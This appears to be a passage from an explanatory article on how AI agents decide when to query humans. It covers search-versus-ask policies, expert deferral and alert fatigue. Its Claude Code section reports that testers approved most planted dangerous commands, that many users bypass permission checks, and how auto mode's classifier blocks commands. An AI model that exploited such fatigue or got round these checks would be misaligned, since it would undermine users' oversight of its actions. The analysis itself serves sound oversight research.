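At 11 questions an hour, an agent that counted only its own waiting time would estimate the query cost at £5, less than a fifth of the true cost.

Sometimes a late answer is as bad as none. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, a suspicious payment goes through if no analyst reviews it before its hold expires.

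### Agents that search, work or ask

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang) studies a setting in which one person supervises several agents, each of which has its own task and lacks one piece of information. For example, a procurement manager's agents might each be buying something without knowing the longest acceptable delivery time, which may or may not be recorded in earlier orders.

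In each period, an agent can either search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing information. It can also submit a question and carry on, then withdraw the question if a search succeeds first. The human is free only in some periods and answers at most one question per period. A central controller makes all the decisions to minimise the total of four costs: the submission and answer fees described earlier, a cost for each search, and a delay cost for each period in which a task is unfinished, which is higher for urgent tasks.

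Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they contain it, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but after three failures the next has only an 8% chance.

An agent with no other work should therefore search until it has failed a certain number of times, then ask. Wang and colleagues give an example with these probabilities in which the delay cost and the answer fee are both 1, a search costs 0.1, and the human is free half the time. The number of failures before asking then depends on the submission fee.

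| Submission fee | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

Once the agent has asked, it should stop after five failed searches in total, under the earlier rule for searching while the human is unavailable. At a submission fee of 60, the agent continues past five failed searches before asking, because success would also save the fee.

### Why an agent with other work should ask sooner

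An agent with other work to do might seem to have less need of a quick answer. Wang and colleagues prove that it can be better off asking earlier. In their example, the delay cost, submission fee and answer fee are all 1, a search costs 0.1, and the human is free half the time. The records contain the answer with probability 0.5, and a single search settles whether they do. The model gives these expected total costs:

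| Agent's other work | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has no other work, it loses nothing by searching while it waits. If it does have other work, searching takes time away from that work, whereas the human can answer while the agent works. Asking first raises the probability that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%, yet it is the better policy. The option to withdraw a question also matters, because if the agent had to stop searching once it had asked, it would do better to search first.

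This pattern was common when Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches and more work. In at least 88% of the settings they examined, adding one unit of work increased the number of questions the human answers under the optimal policy. An agent may therefore query more often only because it has more to do in the meantime.

### Which question to answer first

One simple way to manage the queue is to score each question by its urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer alone, and have the human answer the highest-scoring question first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal, because the best order depends on the other tasks. Their example has three tasks and a human who is always available.

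| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, the human should answer A first, because the expected total cost is 6.10, compared with 6.14 if B goes first. Adding C reverses the order: the expected total cost is 7.65 if A goes first and 7.36 if B does. C always needs the human and B almost always does, so answering A first would usually leave B and C both in the queue. If the human answers B while A searches, A will probably find its own answer and leave the human free for C.

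### A price for each pair of tasks

The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks, so the controller can find the exact optimum only for a few. Wang and colleagues approximate it by solving smaller problems exactly. They calculate the cost of each task if it had a human to itself, and the cost of each pair of tasks if the two shared one. The difference is the pair's price:

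price of a pair = cost when the two share a human − cost when each has its own

If both tasks need the human and the agents have nothing else to do, the less urgent task has to wait. When the human is free half the time, that task waits two extra periods on average, so with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, the pair's extra cost is 2. The policy estimates future costs by adding each task's own cost and the extra cost of each pair. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future costs.

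Wang and colleagues tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, for which they could also calculate the optimum.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.9% | |
| Same method without the pair prices | 1.2% | 21% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 31% | 236% | 18% |
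| Search once, then ask | 43% | 138% | 29% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% | 31% |

The savings of 18% to 31% come mostly from each agent weighing its own costs sensibly, since the version without pair prices achieves nearly all of them. Congestion matters more as the number of tasks grows. With 48 tasks, pair prices saved 12% and spared the human about five answers. They make agents search more, because a successful search also frees the human to help another agent.

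These results assume that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that an agent never acts on a guess. No task can then end in a wrong decision, so asking too little causes only delay and wasted searching. The policy also requires values for how often the human is free and how likely a search is to succeed. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong values, its average cost rose to at most 0.74% above the optimum, but in one case it was 10% above.

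In another experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose suppliers, with a scripted human. When the human was rarely free and searches were expensive, the pair prices saved an average of 11%, but the saving varied too much across the ten runs for this figure to be reliable on its own.

Real people often answer several questions in one sitting, which the model doesn't allow. If the interruption takes up two of the five minutes the accountant spends on each question, answering five at once takes her 17 minutes instead of 25. Batching therefore reduces her time per question, but the first questions have to wait for the rest.

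### Dividing cases among a team

A firm with several experts has to decide which of them handles each case, and each expert can take only a limited number of cases a day. The usual deferral rule sends each case to whoever is most likely to get it right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if one fraud analyst is better than everyone else on every case, this rule sends that analyst everything. The best analyst should instead get the cases that the others are most likely to get wrong.

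Suppose two analysts can each take one more case. On the first case, the better analyst has a 2% chance of error and the weaker analyst 4%. On the second, the chances are 5% and 30%. Assigning the first case to the better analyst and the second to the weaker one gives 0.32 expected errors in total, compared with 0.09 for the reverse assignment.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al.) solves this problem for a whole batch of cases at once. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates each analyst's chance of being right on each case. A solver then looks for the assignment with the best expected result within each analyst's workload limit. The designer can change the limits every day without retraining either model.

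The method was tested on bank-account applications with nine simulated analysts, under six combinations of alert rate and error costs. It reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. In five of the six combinations, it did significantly better than sending each case to the best analyst who still had room. In the sixth, it was no better than random assignment.

Each analyst had to fill an exact quota, so the experiment tested which analyst should get each case, not how many cases to defer. The simulated analysts were also no more likely to make mistakes when they were busy. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving real analysts randomly chosen cases, partly because the analysts' behaviour may change.

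### Whether people get worse as queries increase

Claude Code asks its users for permission before it runs certain commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

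Anthropic used these results to justify a new default called auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user checks commands. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic doesn't mention randomizing the position of the dangerous request, so differences between the testers may explain part of the fall. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot be the main reason they missed them.

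People seem to consider some questions more carefully than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests, though this may be because plans need changing more often.

Medicine has longer experience of this problem, which doctors call alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed 1.3 million reminders about recommended care sent to 112 clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

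Other evidence is mixed. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (2018) cites a study in which the share of drug-allergy alerts that doctors overrode rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, and warns that fatigue from one type of alert may spread to others. But Ancker and colleagues found no effect from the number of patients a clinician saw, and no decline in responses to new reminders over time. They also cite an earlier review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. A doctor may also be right to override an alert, such as a repeated reminder that was irrelevant the first time.

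Radiologists' accuracy has been measured directly. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use data from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. This drop could reflect the time of day as well as the number of images read.

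### How trivial questions can undo oversight of serious ones

If the expert's error probability *e*_h rises with each query, asking about one case reduces the value of asking about later ones. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose a coding agent runs 60 trivial commands and then one that would do £1,000 of damage. Each request for permission costs £0.50 of the user's time. Asking about a trivial command prevents £1 of harm on average, so a rule that treats each command separately would ask about all of them.

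If the agent ran the dangerous command without asking, the damage would be certain, so *e*_m is 1. For a user who has seen few requests, *e*_h is 0.83, and asking is worth £1,000 × (1 − 0.83) = £170. After 60 requests, *e*_h is 0.95, and asking is worth £50.

| Policy | Harm prevented by trivial questions | Harm prevented by the serious question | Query costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the dangerous command only | £0 | £170 | £0.50 | £169.50 |
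| Ask about all 61 commands | £60 | £50 | £30.50 | £79.50 |

The trivial questions are worth £30 more than they cost in time, but they reduce the value of the serious question by £120. To account for this, the agent should ask only when

s(e_m − e_h) > c + (rise in *e*_h per query) × (total stakes of later queries)

If *e*_h rises evenly, each trivial question here adds 0.002 to it, which costs £2 when £1,000 is at stake later. Each question therefore costs £2.50 in total but prevents only £1 of harm.

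Over-querying tires users, which can also make under-querying look optimal. If reviewing the dangerous command cost £60, asking a fresh user would be worthwhile, but asking a tired one would not. A designer who measured *e*_h only on tired users would conclude that human review was not worth its cost.

Users can also stop the questions altogether, but then they don't see the dangerous requests any more than the trivial ones. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

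Auto mode is one way to reduce requests. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to manual approval. The £170 in the calculation depends on whether users examine these rarer requests more carefully, and Anthropic reports no test of this.

### Deferring to an expert who tires

A system can learn to account for the expert's fatigue. Zhang and colleagues trained one with reinforcement learning on simulated experts whose accuracy first rises with practice and then falls as they handle more cases. The system has access to a count of the cases it has already deferred, so it can learn to save the expert for later cases. The designer sets a range for the share of deferred cases, and a penalty grows during training whenever the share falls outside that range.

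The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over all levels of coverage, when the systems had trained on the same pattern of fatigue.

| Expert | Best method that ignores fatigue | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Tires normally | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Tires rapidly | 67.4% | 72.4% |

The advantage grows from 0.8 to 5 points as fatigue becomes more severe. But the reward counts every error equally, so it doesn't favor saving a fresh expert for the cases where a mistake would be most serious.

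Mou and colleagues studied experts whose accuracy changes over time regardless of how many cases they get. Their system uses the time and the expert's latest known results to decide when to defer. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day, the system raised the average AUROC for detecting 14 findings from 0.792 to 0.837. The researchers had exaggerated the fatigue to make differences between methods easier to see. In tests using real answers from three people who had labelled photographs, it raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain could be due to chance.

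Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. Feedback on the expert's answers mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern, but the system gets feedback only on cases it defers. If it stops deferring because the expert is tired, it gets no evidence that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest that it should still defer a case occasionally to check.
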